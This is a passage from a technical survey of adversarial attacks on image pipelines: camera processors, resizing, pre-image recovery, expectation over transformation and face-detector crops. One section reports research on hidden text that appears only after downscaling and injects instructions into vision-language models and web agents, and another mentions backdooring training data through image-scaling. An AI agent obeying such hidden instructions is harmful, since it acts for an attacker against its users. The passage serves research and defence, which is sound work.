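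*TVRN* keeps its copy of the codec but retrains it at every training step, using the real codec's output both as the forward value and as a new target for the copy. An attacker could do the same during PGD, which would merge Phan and colleagues' two rounds into one and use each query for both the attack and the copy's training. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses a similar loop against an entire black-box classifier, alternating between training a copy and attacking it.

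When the attacker doesn't know the codec, a rough imitation of all codecs may work better than a precise copy of the wrong one. *COVER* (2026) designs video watermarks to survive compression by an unknown codec. It trains them against random chains of simple differentiable operations, such as blurring, resizing and reducing colour detail, that imitate damage common to many codecs.

### When the first stage enlarges the perturbation

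Phan and colleagues found that the first stage can help the attacker as well as hinder it. They put the triplet lens and the Mali C71 in front of a ResNet-152 that its developers had made robust with denoising layers and adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). The attack succeeded on up to 58.2% of pictures, compared with the developers' reported 26.6%. Both attacks used a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps, but the developers applied the budget at the classifier's input, while Phan and colleagues applied it to the picture on the screen. Their perturbation was larger than 16/255 when it reached the classifier.

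Ordinary camera steps can do this. Many processors brighten dark areas with a tone curve. Suppose the curve takes the square root of each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising a dark pixel from 0.04 by 16/255 raises its output by about 31/255, while the same increase to a bright pixel at 0.8 raises its output by only about 9/255.

Sharpening has a similar effect. A filter that outputs 1.5 times a pixel minus half its neighbour leaves flat areas unchanged, but if the attacker raises the pixel by ε and lowers the neighbour by ε, the output rises by 2ε. For small changes under an L∞ budget, the most a first stage can multiply a perturbation by is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of J. This is 2 for the sharpening filter and 1 for the four-pixel system's averaging, so the averaging can't enlarge a perturbation.

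As Phan and colleagues say, the 58.2% result doesn't refute the developers' figure, because the classifier received perturbations beyond the limit it was tested at. Enlargement of the perturbations may not explain the whole difference, since photographing a screen also changes colours and adds noise, which could weaken a classifier that never trained on such pictures. Attacking the classifier directly with a budget as large as the perturbations leaving the processor would separate the two effects.

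A perturbation budget for testing the whole system should limit changes to the scene or the submitted file, because that describes what the attacker can change and what a bystander might notice. A limit at the classifier's input is better suited to comparing classifiers. Equal budgets in the two places can allow very different perturbations. Phan and colleagues limited changes to the raw file to 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, or 3.1% of the range, which is almost the same fraction as 8/255. But raw values are proportional to the light received, so a tone curve can make that change much larger in dark areas. A test of the whole system should therefore also state how large the perturbation is when it reaches the classifier.

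### Training the classifier behind its first stage

Phan and colleagues recommend training robust classifiers with the camera processor in mind, and weighing robustness against image quality when designing the camera. They didn't test either idea, but their main experiment shows that training on ordinary processed pictures isn't enough. The attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time against the ResNet-101, which they had fine-tuned that way.

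The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on larger adversarial perturbations of its own input. If the processor can double a perturbation of size ε, the developer trains at 2ε. This doesn't require a copy of the processor, but it trains the classifier to resist many patterns that the processor would never produce, and robustness to larger perturbations usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

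Alternatively, the developer can create perturbations at the real input, using a local copy to compute the gradients, and train the classifier on the real processor's outputs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so one pass at three seconds each would take 44 days. But that delay comes from the laboratory setup. The Mali C71 can process up to 100 frames a second, and at that rate one pass would take under four hours. A camera manufacturer could therefore do this training more easily than an outside researcher.

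A classifier trained this way may learn to resist only perturbations that exploit errors in the developer's copy, and would then look robust in any test that used the same copy. Before trusting the result, the developer should train a fresh local copy against the finished classifier. They should also repeat the test for each camera, since a perturbation that fools a classifier behind one processor can fail behind another.

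## Attacking the second model first and working back to an input

Most of the attacks so far pass a gradient back through the first stage, or through an approximation of it, at every step. An attacker can instead start by running PGD on the second model alone, from its actual input y = t(x), until they reach a point y* that gets the wrong label. They then look for a pre-image of y*, which is an original picture that the first stage turns into y*, and want the one that differs least from x.

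### The nearest pre-image

Sitawarin and colleagues state the second step as a constrained problem. Over all valid pictures z, the attacker minimises

|z − x|² subject to t(z) = y*

Any z that meets the constraint fools the system, because the second model receives exactly y*. How hard it is to find such a z depends on the first stage.

For a linear first stage, such as a resize or a crop, there is a formula. Write t(x) = Mx, where M is a table of fixed weights (and also the Jacobian J). The change δ = z − x must then satisfy Mδ = y* − y. A resize that shrinks the picture has fewer outputs than inputs, so many different changes satisfy this. The shortest is

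δ = M⁺(y* − y), where M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of M, in the form that applies when all the outputs can vary independently. Any other solution equals this δ plus a change that M maps to zero. That change is perpendicular to δ, so adding it makes the solution longer.

In the four-pixel system, all pixels start at 0.5, the score 2y₁ − y₂ − 0.35 is 0.15, and v = (2, −1). The shortest move of y to the decision boundary is −0.15v/|v|², which is (−0.06, 0.03). Since the first stage averages pairs of pixels, MMᵀ is half the identity and M⁺ = 2Mᵀ. The nearest pre-image therefore changes the pixels by

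(−0.06, −0.06, 0.03, 0.03)

This brings the score to exactly 0, where the label is about to flip. Making the whole change 10% larger lowers the score to −0.015, and the label flips.

The change needed to reach the boundary has an L2 size of 0.095. The earlier attack, which moved every pixel by the same amount, needed a change of 0.05 per pixel, or 0.1 in L2. Working back therefore gives a smaller perturbation under L2 but a larger one under L∞.

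For a real picture resized from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224, M has about 53 billion entries per colour channel, nearly all of them zero. The attacker can instead use two separate tables of weights, L for height and R for width, which have only 229,376 entries each. The output is LXR, where X is the picture, so the change to the picture is L⁺(Y* − Y)R⁺, where Y and Y* are the current and desired outputs.

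The type of resize determines how large the perturbation to the large picture has to be. A nearest-neighbour resize keeps one pixel from each block, so the formula puts the whole change on that pixel, and the perturbation has the same L2 size in the large picture as in the small one. If the resize averages every pixel in a 4 × 4 block, all 16 pixels must move as far as the output does, and the L2 size is four times as large. A standard bilinear resize that shrinks the picture by more than half uses four pixels per output, and the L2 size grows by a factor of between one and two.

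The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If it gives a value below 0 or above 1, the attacker needs a numerical solver that keeps pixels within those limits, and may have to accept an output that only approximates y*. Rounding pixels to whole levels from 0 to 255 when saving the picture also shifts the output slightly. This shift can undo the misclassification if the attacker has gone only just past the boundary, so it helps to aim further beyond it.

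### When working back fails

Some outputs have no pre-image. Suppose the first stage enlarges a single pixel of value 0.5 into two copies, so that y₁ and y₂ are always equal. The second model's gradient still leads to (0.434, 0.533), but no input produces that output. The closest reachable output is about (0.484, 0.484), which scores 0.134 and keeps the original label. Any pixel value below 0.35 flips the label, but the attacker can find such a value only by searching among the reachable outputs.

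Rounding also limits which outputs the first stage can produce. If the four-pixel system rounds both averages to the nearest 0.25, the pre-image found above still produces 0.5 and 0.5, so the second model's input doesn't change. The attacker has to lower both pixels in the first pair by slightly more than 0.125, which takes y₁ to 0.25. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 makes the attack easier, because lowering both pixels by slightly more than 0.05 takes y₁ to 0.4 and flips the label, with an L2 change of about 0.071.

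Even when a pre-image exists, it may be far from the original input. Suppose the first stage reduces the contrast of the second pair by a factor of ten. Raising y₂ by 0.03 then requires raising both of its pixels by 0.3, and the pre-image of the nearest boundary point is an L2 distance of 0.43 from the original input. Lowering the first pair by 0.075 and leaving the second pair alone reaches the boundary with a change of only 0.11. The second model's gradient doesn't reveal this, because it is taken with respect to the first stage's output rather than the input pixels. If the first stage is linear, with matrix M, the attacker can correct for this. The smallest input change that moves the output by Δ has a squared L2 size of Δᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹Δ, and minimising that quantity leads to the same perturbation as attacking both stages together.

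Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe how approximate pre-images can fail. Attacks that see only labels finish very close to the decision boundary, so a small error in working back can return the picture to its correct label. In the paper's tests, attacking the resize and the classifier together with 5,000 queries did better than attacking them in turn with 20,000. The two-step attack did worst against a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours and is hard to invert. With this filter, using more queries on the classifier made the final result worse, because it moved the target point closer to the boundary. Gao and colleagues suspect that the two-step attack works only when the target point gets the wrong label with high confidence. An attacker with gradients can easily find such a point by running PGD for longer,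 but its pre-image will usually differ more from the original picture.

When the first stage is not linear, Sitawarin and colleagues relax the constraint and minimise

|z − x|² + λ|t(z) − y*|²

using a differentiable approximation of t. A small λ keeps the picture close to the original, and a large one pulls the output towards y*. They search for the smallest λ that still gives a wrong label, at a cost of one query per value tried. The output doesn't have to reach y*, which now serves only as a direction to head in.

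### The Bypassing and Biased-Gradient attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues used these ideas to build two attacks on a classifier that returned only labels. Both can use HopSkipJump, an existing attack that starts from a wrongly labelled picture and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then sends many randomly perturbed copies to the classifier and averages the perturbations, reversing the sign of any whose copy loses the wrong label. This average approximates the gradient, and the attack uses it to take a step, then repeats the process.

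In the Bypassing attack, the attacker shrinks or crops the picture with the operation they have identified and runs HopSkipJump on the result. Since the first stage is idempotent, each query reaches the classifier unchanged. The pseudo-inverse then gives the full-size picture. For a crop, this means putting the original border back.

Bypassing doesn't work when the first stage rounds, because HopSkipJump needs to make small continuous changes to the classifier's input. In the Biased-Gradient attack, the attacker therefore adds a random perturbation to the original picture, runs their own copy of the first stage on the result, and sends the output. They then treat the change in that output as the direction they have tested, so any part of the perturbation that the first stage erases drops out of the gradient estimate. They pass this estimate back through a smooth version of the first stage,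 such as Shin and Song's for JPEG, to get a gradient for the original picture.

The table gives the average L2 perturbation for attacks that can succeed with any wrong label, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and 5,000 queries per picture. Without a first stage, HopSkipJump's average was 3.6.

| First stage | Ignoring it | Bypassing | Biased-Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
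| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Bilinear resize, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Bilinear resize, 256 to 224 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | – | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | – | 1.5 |

With the nearest-neighbour resize, Bypassing brings the perturbation back to almost the size it had without a first stage, as the formula predicts. An attack that ignores the resize and spreads its perturbation evenly over a 1024 × 1024 picture has only 1/20.9 of its squared length on pixels that the resize keeps. To have the same effect, the perturbation must be 4.57 times as long, which explains the figure for ignoring the resize (3.6 × 4.57 = 16.5). The same calculation gives 8.2 for a 512 × 512 picture, and the measured value was 8.1. The extra length therefore seems to come almost entirely from perturbing pixels that the resize discards.

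Sitawarin and colleagues write that Bypassing is preferable at every size they tried, but it did worse than ignoring the resize for the bilinear resize from 256 to 224. When a picture shrinks this little, neighbouring outputs share input pixels, so the resize partly smooths away fine patterns. The pseudo-inverse probably has to amplify those patterns greatly to preserve them. Biased-Gradient avoids the problem because it favours directions that survive the resize.

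The classifier was easier to fool with JPEG and 4-bit rounding in front of it than with no first stage. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain why, but the rounding example above suggests it is because a small change to the input can cross a rounding threshold and produce a much larger change in the output. The effect also grows with compression. Biased-Gradient needed a perturbation of 2.8 at JPEG quality 100, 2.3 at quality 80 and 1.5 at quality 60.

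These figures use the best settings for each attack, and tuning matters a great deal. With HopSkipJump's default step size, Biased-Gradient needed a perturbation of 22.2 on JPEG at quality 60, and the attack that ignored JPEG needed 29.2. An attacker would need extra queries on a few pictures to find good settings. The gains were also smaller for neural first stages, which aren't idempotent. Biased-Gradient reduced the perturbation from 25.1 to 15.8 on one neural compressor, and from 24.4 to 10.5 on a neural denoiser.

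### What carries over when the gradients are known

An attacker who has the second model's gradients doesn't need HopSkipJump or either method of choosing queries, because backpropagation gives v exactly. The recovery step stays the same, since it depends only on the first stage. The replacement-gradient attack, which passes the gradient back through a smooth version of the first stage, also carries over unchanged.

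The fall from 16.5 to 3.7 measures how much a label-only attack wastes on discarded pixels. PGD through a known resize doesn't gain as much, because those pixels have zero gradient and it already wastes nothing on them.

For a linear first stage, such an attacker has little reason to work in two steps, because PGD on the whole system is just as simple and measures the perturbation where the budget applies. For other first stages, replacing the second term of the relaxed problem with the classifier's loss has the same effect and removes the need to choose y*. Working back is more useful to an attacker who wants the second model to receive a particular picture.

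### Pictures that change when a system shrinks them

In an image-scaling attack, y* is an unrelated picture. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) required that the large picture make sense to a person and that shrinking it produce a chosen picture with a different meaning. Xiao and colleagues automated the attack in 2019 and used it on the commercial services whose resizing settings they had inferred. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) shows that one file can turn into two unrelated pictures at two different sizes. *Adversarial RAW* extends the attack to cameras, where the picture must pass through the imaging pipeline as well as the resize.

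In this attack, the classifier correctly labels the picture it receives, so making the classifier more robust doesn't help. The attack can also target training. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how manipulated training images can look harmless at full size because the manipulation appears only after downscaling.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why the attack succeeds. Let β be the factor by which the resize shrinks each side, and σ the width, in pixels, of the window it uses to compute each output. The share of pixels that affect the result is at most σ²/β². For a resize from 1024 to 224, this is 4.8% with nearest-neighbour interpolation (σ = 1) and 19% with a bilinear window two pixels wide. The attacker changes only those pixels, so the picture looks almost unchanged. A larger original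 makes the attack easier, and the attacker usually chooses its size.

OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed-width windows in the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined. Pillow widened the window in proportion to β for every method except nearest-neighbour, so every pixel affected the result. The researchers hid one ImageNet picture in another and checked whether the classifier gave the scaled image the hidden picture's label. It almost always did with all three libraries, and the lowest rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method.

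Thirty-six people also viewed the full-size pictures. When OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank the picture by more than a factor of five, participants usually failed to notice the hidden picture. They always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change pixels everywhere.

### Defences against hidden pictures

The simplest defence is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block equally. It can leave faint traces of the hidden picture that sometimes cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore also proposed filters that run before the resize and rebuild the pixels it relies on from their neighbours. One filter uses the median of the surrounding pixels, and the other picks one of them at random.

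Other defences try to detect the attack. One test in *Decamouflage* (2020) reveals a hidden picture by shrinking the image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck report reliably detecting attacks that replace the entire scaled picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

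Gao and colleagues tested the two filters and three detection methods from *Decamouflage* against an attacker who hides only a small adversarial perturbation, and found that four of the five defences could still be exploited. The detectors rely on a large difference between the original and scaled pictures, which a small perturbation doesn't produce. The median filter is also weaker, because the attacker needs to move each median only slightly.

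How much the attacker gains depends on how one measures the perturbation. Gao and colleagues divide its L2 size by the scaling factor to compare pictures of different sizes. By that measure, after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump needed a median perturbation of 0.94 on 224 × 224 pictures and 0.28 on 672 × 672 pictures. Multiplying the second figure by the scaling factor of three gives 0.84, almost the same as for the small pictures. The undivided sizes are also similar for faces, at about 3.5 or 3.6 for widths of 224, 672 and 1120 pixels. The resize makes the classifier hardly any easier to fool, but the same perturbation is harder to see in a picture with many more pixels.

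The median filter more than doubled the perturbation the attacker needed for 672 × 672 pictures, from 0.28 to 0.68. Gao and colleagues still count this as a successful attack on the defence because 0.68 is below 0.94.

The random filter was the only defence they couldn't exploit. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel equal weight, as area scaling does, so no small set of pixels controls the output. They recommend choosing a resize method with this property rather than adding a filter to a vulnerable one. None of this matters much under an L∞ budget, because concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels doesn't reduce the largest change to any one pixel.

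### Perturbations that wait for preprocessing

An image-scaling attack is obvious to anyone who looks at the shrunken picture. The pictures made in *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) look the same before and after preprocessing, but classifiers tend to label them correctly only before it. Each picture contains two perturbations. The first is mostly coarse patterns, which mislead the classifier and survive shrinking and JPEG compression. The second is mostly fine patterns, which counteract the first until preprocessing removes them.

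With a budget of 16/255, these pictures fooled robust classifiers an average of 96.3% of the time after scaling and compression. Before preprocessing, adversarially trained models labelled more than 84% of them correctly. Ordinary models labelled only about 63% correctly, so a label check would expose over a third of the pictures. Zou and colleagues also tested the pictures on a detector of adversarial examples, and 89.2% passed, about four times the rate for other attacks.

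The camouflage slightly lowers the attack's success rate. Without this second perturbation, the average success rate in a test on 12 models was 92.8%, but the models labelled only 7.2% of the pictures correctly beforehand. Ten rounds of optimising the camouflage raised the share labelled correctly to 37.2% and lowered the success rate to 91.6%. The full attack uses 100 rounds.

Zou and colleagues optimised these pictures over a range of sizes and JPEG qualities, so unlike an exact pre-image, they don't depend on one particular resize. But if the target system neither scales nor compresses its input, the attack never activates. The camouflage also helps only if the defender checks the picture before preprocessing it. A detector that runs on the classifier's input would receive the activated version, which is an ordinary adversarial example.

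### Text that appears only at low resolution

Trail of Bits had shown that resizing a picture can reveal hidden instructions to a commercial model, provided the attacker matches the exact resizing algorithm and library. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested whether hidden text could work when the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or library. They showed 300 pictures they had made to four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not report the hidden instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but did after they shrank the picture.

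| Size after shrinking | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75 |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68 |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85 |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60 |

The strongest alternative method for generating such pictures reached 41.08% at 64 × 64. Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test and don't assume that deployed models shrink their inputs so far. The attack rarely worked at 224 pixels and above, the sizes image classifiers commonly use. The measure also depends on the models' outputs, so it doesn't show that a person would miss the text in the full-size picture.

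A model may also notice an instruction without following it. Two models, acting as agents, browsed web pages that contained the pictures. Gemini-3-Flash noticed the instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33%, but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. With 300 cases, these increases in harmful actions amount to five and six cases, which could be due to chance.

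*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher success with hidden prompts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the evidence is weak. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results give 87% for one search method and 91% for the other. The experiments used only 20 pictures and one model.

Defences that work against ordinary image-scaling attacks did almost nothing against Zhao and colleagues' pictures. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67–69% of the time after area scaling, median filtering, JPEG compression, smoothing or random masking. This is probably because text that remains legible at 64 × 64 must consist of coarse shapes, which these operations preserve.

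A detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions did better. It rejects a picture if text shows up consistently in the small versions but not in the large one, and it reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. An attack adapted to the detector succeeded 42.5% of the time without the detector and 15.0% with it. These rates depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether a model has read the text. Under a stricter rule, the 61.4% and 24.3% became 15.7% and 5.7%. The detector rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the main test, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

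## When the first stage moves, rounds or crops the input

A perturbation tuned to one version of the first stage can fail when the deployed version treats the picture slightly differently. This can happen in four ways:

- The perturbation lands in the wrong place, because the system samples the picture at different positions or at a different scale.
- A crop discards the part of the picture that carries the perturbation.
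- Rounding removes the perturbation, often when the attacker saves the picture as a file.
- The perturbation changes the first stage's own behaviour, for example by moving the box that a face detector draws.

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured all of these except rounding. They started with photographs perturbed for a resize of the whole photograph, then changed the processing one part at a time until it matched a realistic face recognition system. The table shows how many percentage points each change lowered or raised the success rate. MIM is a version of PGD that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The other attack concentrates its budget on the face.

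| Attack | Crop | New sampling | Rotation | Moved landmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | −4.7 | −26.6 | −1.5 | +1.8 | −30.9 |
| Face-concentrated | −0.4 | −9.5 | −0.4 | +3.8 | −6.6 |

The figures depend on the order of the changes, so they are better evidence of which change matters most than of the exact size of its effect. Cropping had little effect even though it discarded 39% of the photograph. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so perturbing the background doesn't reduce how much the face can be perturbed. Under an L2 budget, an evenly spread perturbation would keep only about 78% of its length after the same crop.

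### Perturbations that land on the wrong pixels

In the four-pixel system, every pixel is 0.5 and the score is 2y₁ − y₂ − 0.35 = 0.15. The attack −ε(1, 1, −1, −1) lowers the first pair, raises the second and reduces the score by 3ε. If the averaging windows shift by one pixel, wrapping round at the end, then y₁ = (x₂ + x₃)/2 and y₂ = (x₄ + x₁)/2. Each window now contains one lowered pixel and one raised pixel, so both averages stay at 0.5 and the attack has no effect at any budget ε.

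Shifting the sampling positions by a fraction of a pixel can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues shrank photographs from 256 to 112 pixels a side and moved the sampling positions by half an output pixel, keeping the scale and crop the same. On one recognition model, MIM's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. A shift of a quarter of a pixel reduced it to 28.0%. The face-concentrated attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any of the four models.

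The difference comes from how fine the patterns are. Suppose a perturbation is a wave that repeats every p pixels, and the sampling grid moves by s pixels. The new samples have a correlation with the old ones of about

cos(2πs/p)

Half an output pixel is 1.14 input pixels here. After a shift of that size, a wave that repeats every 16 input pixels has a correlation of 0.90 with the original, but for a wave that repeats every two pixels the correlation is −0.90, so the classifier receives almost the opposite of the intended pattern.

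The attacker can avoid most of this loss by using coarser patterns. When Parlayıcı and colleagues built MIM's perturbation at 128 × 128 and enlarged it, the half-pixel shift lowered the success rate by an average of 4.5 points instead of 30.0, and success without the shift rose from 59.3% to 62.9%. At 64 × 64, the loss fell to 1.2 points, but success without the shift also fell, to 42.9%.

Coarse patterns are still sensitive to scale. On the same recognition model, the face-concentrated attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the face was the expected size, 71.0% when the scale was off by a factor of 1.28, and 52.3% when it was off by a factor of 1.47.

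When models share a sampling grid, attacks can also appear to transfer better than they do. Three of the four models take 112 × 112 inputs, and the fourth, FaceNet, takes 160 × 160. When the researchers made FaceNet use the same grid as the others, MIM lost 28.5 points on moving to the realistic system, up from 9.5. Part of MIM's apparent success on unfamiliar models had come from the test resizing every picture in the same way.

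### Averaging over transformations

An attacker who doesn't know which alignment the system will use can optimise for several at once. In the four-pixel system, the gradient of the score is (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5) with the original windows and (−0.5, 1, 1, −0.5) with the shifted ones. The average is

(0.25, 1, 0.25, −0.5)

Its signs give the attack −ε(1, 1, 1, −1), which lowers the score by 2ε under either alignment. The ε needed to flip the label rises from 0.05 to 0.075, but the attacker no longer needs to know which alignment applies.

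Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). Let T be a probability distribution over versions of the first stage. The attacker looks for the δ within budget that maximises the average loss

E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), c) ], with t drawn from T

At each PGD step, they draw K versions t₁ to t_K, run the picture through each one, and average the gradients:

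(1/K) Σ Jₖᵀvₖ

Each version has its own Jacobian Jₖ and its own vₖ, taken at that version's output, so a step takes about K times as much computation as an ordinary one. If the first stage is only available through queries, the attacker also needs a replacement gradient or an imitation for each version. To reduce computation when making textures for 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues took the average of 40 views at each step but reused up to 32 from the previous step.

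In their two-dimensional test, they applied random combinations of scaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifting, brightness changes and noise to each picture. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 96.4% of the transformed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs because of its texture, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. This worked even though their simulation only crudely approximated real printing, lighting and camera noise, so T doesn't have to be exact.

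But the range of T has to be roughly right. The next table extends the four-pixel example to all four possible shifts and gives the change in the score, which the attacker wants to lower.

| Attack built for | Budget to flip the label | No shift | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no shift | 0.05 | −3ε | 0 | +3ε | 0 |
| no shift or one pixel | 0.075 | −2ε | −2ε | +ε | +ε |
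| all four | 0.15 | −ε | −ε | −ε | −ε |

An attack can move the score the wrong way outside the range it was built for. Covering all four shifts avoids this but takes three times the original budget. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Some ranges are too wide for any attack. For example, if the first stage replaced every pixel with a random value, none of the attacker's changes would reach the classifier.

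The probabilities matter as well as the range. If the attacker gives the original alignment a 90% chance and the shifted one 10%, the average gradient is (0.85, 1, −0.35, −0.5). Its signs match those of the original attack, which does nothing under the shift. Optimising the average can produce an attack that fails in unlikely cases, so an attacker who needs every version to work should optimise the worst case instead.

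In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) tested how the range of rotations or sizes used in optimisation affects adversarial patches, small printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. They optimised patches for 100 target labels over a limited range, then tested them over the full range on 512 images. Patches optimised for a wider range of angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average one. Size mattered most, and patches optimised at large sizes worked more often when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged, perhaps because large patches rely less on individual pixels.

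For attackers who know little about the transformation, *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) suggests training on random combinations of basic changes to frequencies, positions and colours. In its experiments, these perturbations also worked under various transformations not used in training. Attacks now use EOT for routine preprocessing too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) creates images with a generator whose output size differs from the classifier's input size, so it averages the loss over random resizes, interpolation methods and slightly off-centre crops.

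Optimising an attack over random variations only partly substitutes for knowing the first stage. For the face-concentrated attack, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that averaging over random scales raised success on the realistic system by 6.15 points, and that optimising through the actual alignment step added another 6.08.

They also measured what it costs to prepare for two systems. One version of MIM optimised only for the aligned crop, while another chose at random between the aligned crop and the whole photograph at each step. On two recognition models that they had not used to build the attack, the success rates (in per cent) were:

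| Attack built for | Model A, aligned | Model A, whole photograph | Model B, aligned | Model B, whole photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned crop only | 89.7 | 46.7 | 75.3 | 51.7 |
| both | 77.3 | 82.0 | 60.3 | 70.7 |

Compared with building an attack for the aligned crop alone, building it for both the crop and the whole photograph loses 12 to 15 points on the crop and gains 19 to 35 on the photograph. An attacker who is confident about how the target processes its input should therefore build for that processing alone.

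### When the attacker doesn't know the face detector

Croft and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the exact recognition model but not the face detector. They perturbed 3,000 photographs of 300 people using three attacks, MIM, LowKey and TIP-IM. LowKey also optimises a blurred copy of the picture, and TIP-IM randomly rotates and distorts the picture at each step. The researchers ran every attack with each of seven detectors, then tested the perturbed photographs with all seven.

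Attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when the perturbations were built and tested with the same detector. The lowest success rate, 22%, came from LowKey perturbations built with the detectors MediaPipe or Centerface and tested with OpenCV, but perturbations built with OpenCV succeeded 95% of the time with MediaPipe and 92% with Centerface. The overlap between two detectors' boxes is the same whichever one is used to build the perturbation, so overlap alone cannot predict the result. For perturbations built with Centerface, overlap explained only 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

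Croft and colleagues then applied a form of EOT, averaging the loss at each step over nine versions of the picture: five cropped by randomly chosen detectors and four randomly resized with randomly chosen interpolation methods. The table shows results for LowKey. The ordinary attack used the MTCNN detector. Similarity between the perturbed photograph and the original runs from −1 to 1, and the attacker wants it to be low.

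| Detector in the system | Similarity, ordinary | Success (%), ordinary | Similarity, averaged | Success (%), averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 | 100 | −0.17 | 100 |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99 | −0.07 | 100 |
| YOLO | 0.04 | 98 | −0.06 | 100 |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66 | 0.16 | 90 |
| Centerface | 0.46 | 94 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 96 | 0.27 | 100 |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95 | 0.29 | 100 |

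Averaging made the attack weaker with MTCNN and stronger with every other detector, as the four-pixel example would suggest. The random crops came from the same software library as the seven tested detectors, so the attacker was choosing from a list that included the detector in use. The gain from 66% to 90% therefore doesn't show how well the method would work against a detector that isn't on the list.

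Much of the change doesn't show up in the success rates. Switching from MTCNN to Dlib moved the similarity from −0.58 to 0.56, but success fell by only four points. Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same problem when they varied MIM's budget. Moving to the realistic system lowered success by 2.7 points at 8/255, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at 32/255. The drop was small at the smallest budget because the attack rarely worked there, and small at the largest because it nearly always worked. The shift in similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037 across this range of budgets.

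The size of Croft and colleagues' perturbations is uncertain. Their paper lists maximum changes of 8 or 12, presumably in levels out of 255. Changes that small would give a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 26 decibels, but the paper reports about 12.5, which corresponds to a typical change of around 60 levels. Either the researchers calculated the ratio in an unusual way or the perturbations were much larger than the stated limits.

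Croft and colleagues also conclude that the interpolation method used for resizing hardly matters. This holds for the bilinear, bicubic and area methods, but one row of their results contradicts it. When they built MIM with nearest-neighbour resizing, the similarity was 0.99 with each of the other three methods, so the attack had almost no effect. When they built it with any of those three, the similarity was between −0.16 and −0.09.

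When the attack uses nearest-neighbour resizing, MIM changes only the few pixels that the resize keeps. A resizing method that averages neighbouring pixels then dilutes those changes. LowKey's blurring and TIP-IM's random distortions spread the gradient over more pixels, which may be why both still worked. But dilution can't explain why MIM also failed when the system used nearest-neighbour resizing, with a similarity of 0.87. The optimisation may have gone wrong, or the test may have sampled slightly different pixels than the attack did.

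Apart from this row, the finding is compatible with the large effect of a half-pixel shift. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that changing the interpolation method does not change the region or scale, which are what matter in their account.

### When the perturbation moves the crop

For most of their experiments, Croft and colleagues reused the face box from the original photograph, whereas a real system would run the detector on the perturbed one. When they reran detection on the perturbed photographs, with MTCNN in both the attack and the system, the new boxes for LowKey overlapped the old ones by an average of 0.94 (the shared area divided by the combined area). LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, so its effect, measured from a perfect match of 1, fell by about 18%, from 1.58 to 1.30. For MIM, the similarity rose from −0.16 to 0.00. TIP-IM barely changed, possibly because its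 random distortions had already made it robust to small shifts.

The product rule shows what an attack misses when it keeps the crop fixed. Let s(x) be the position of the crop that the detector chooses for x, treated as a single number for simplicity. Let C(s) be the table of weights that crops the picture at s and resizes it. The first stage is then t(x) = C(s(x))x, and the input appears in it twice. Differentiating gives

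J = C(s) + (C′(s)x)(∇s)ᵀ

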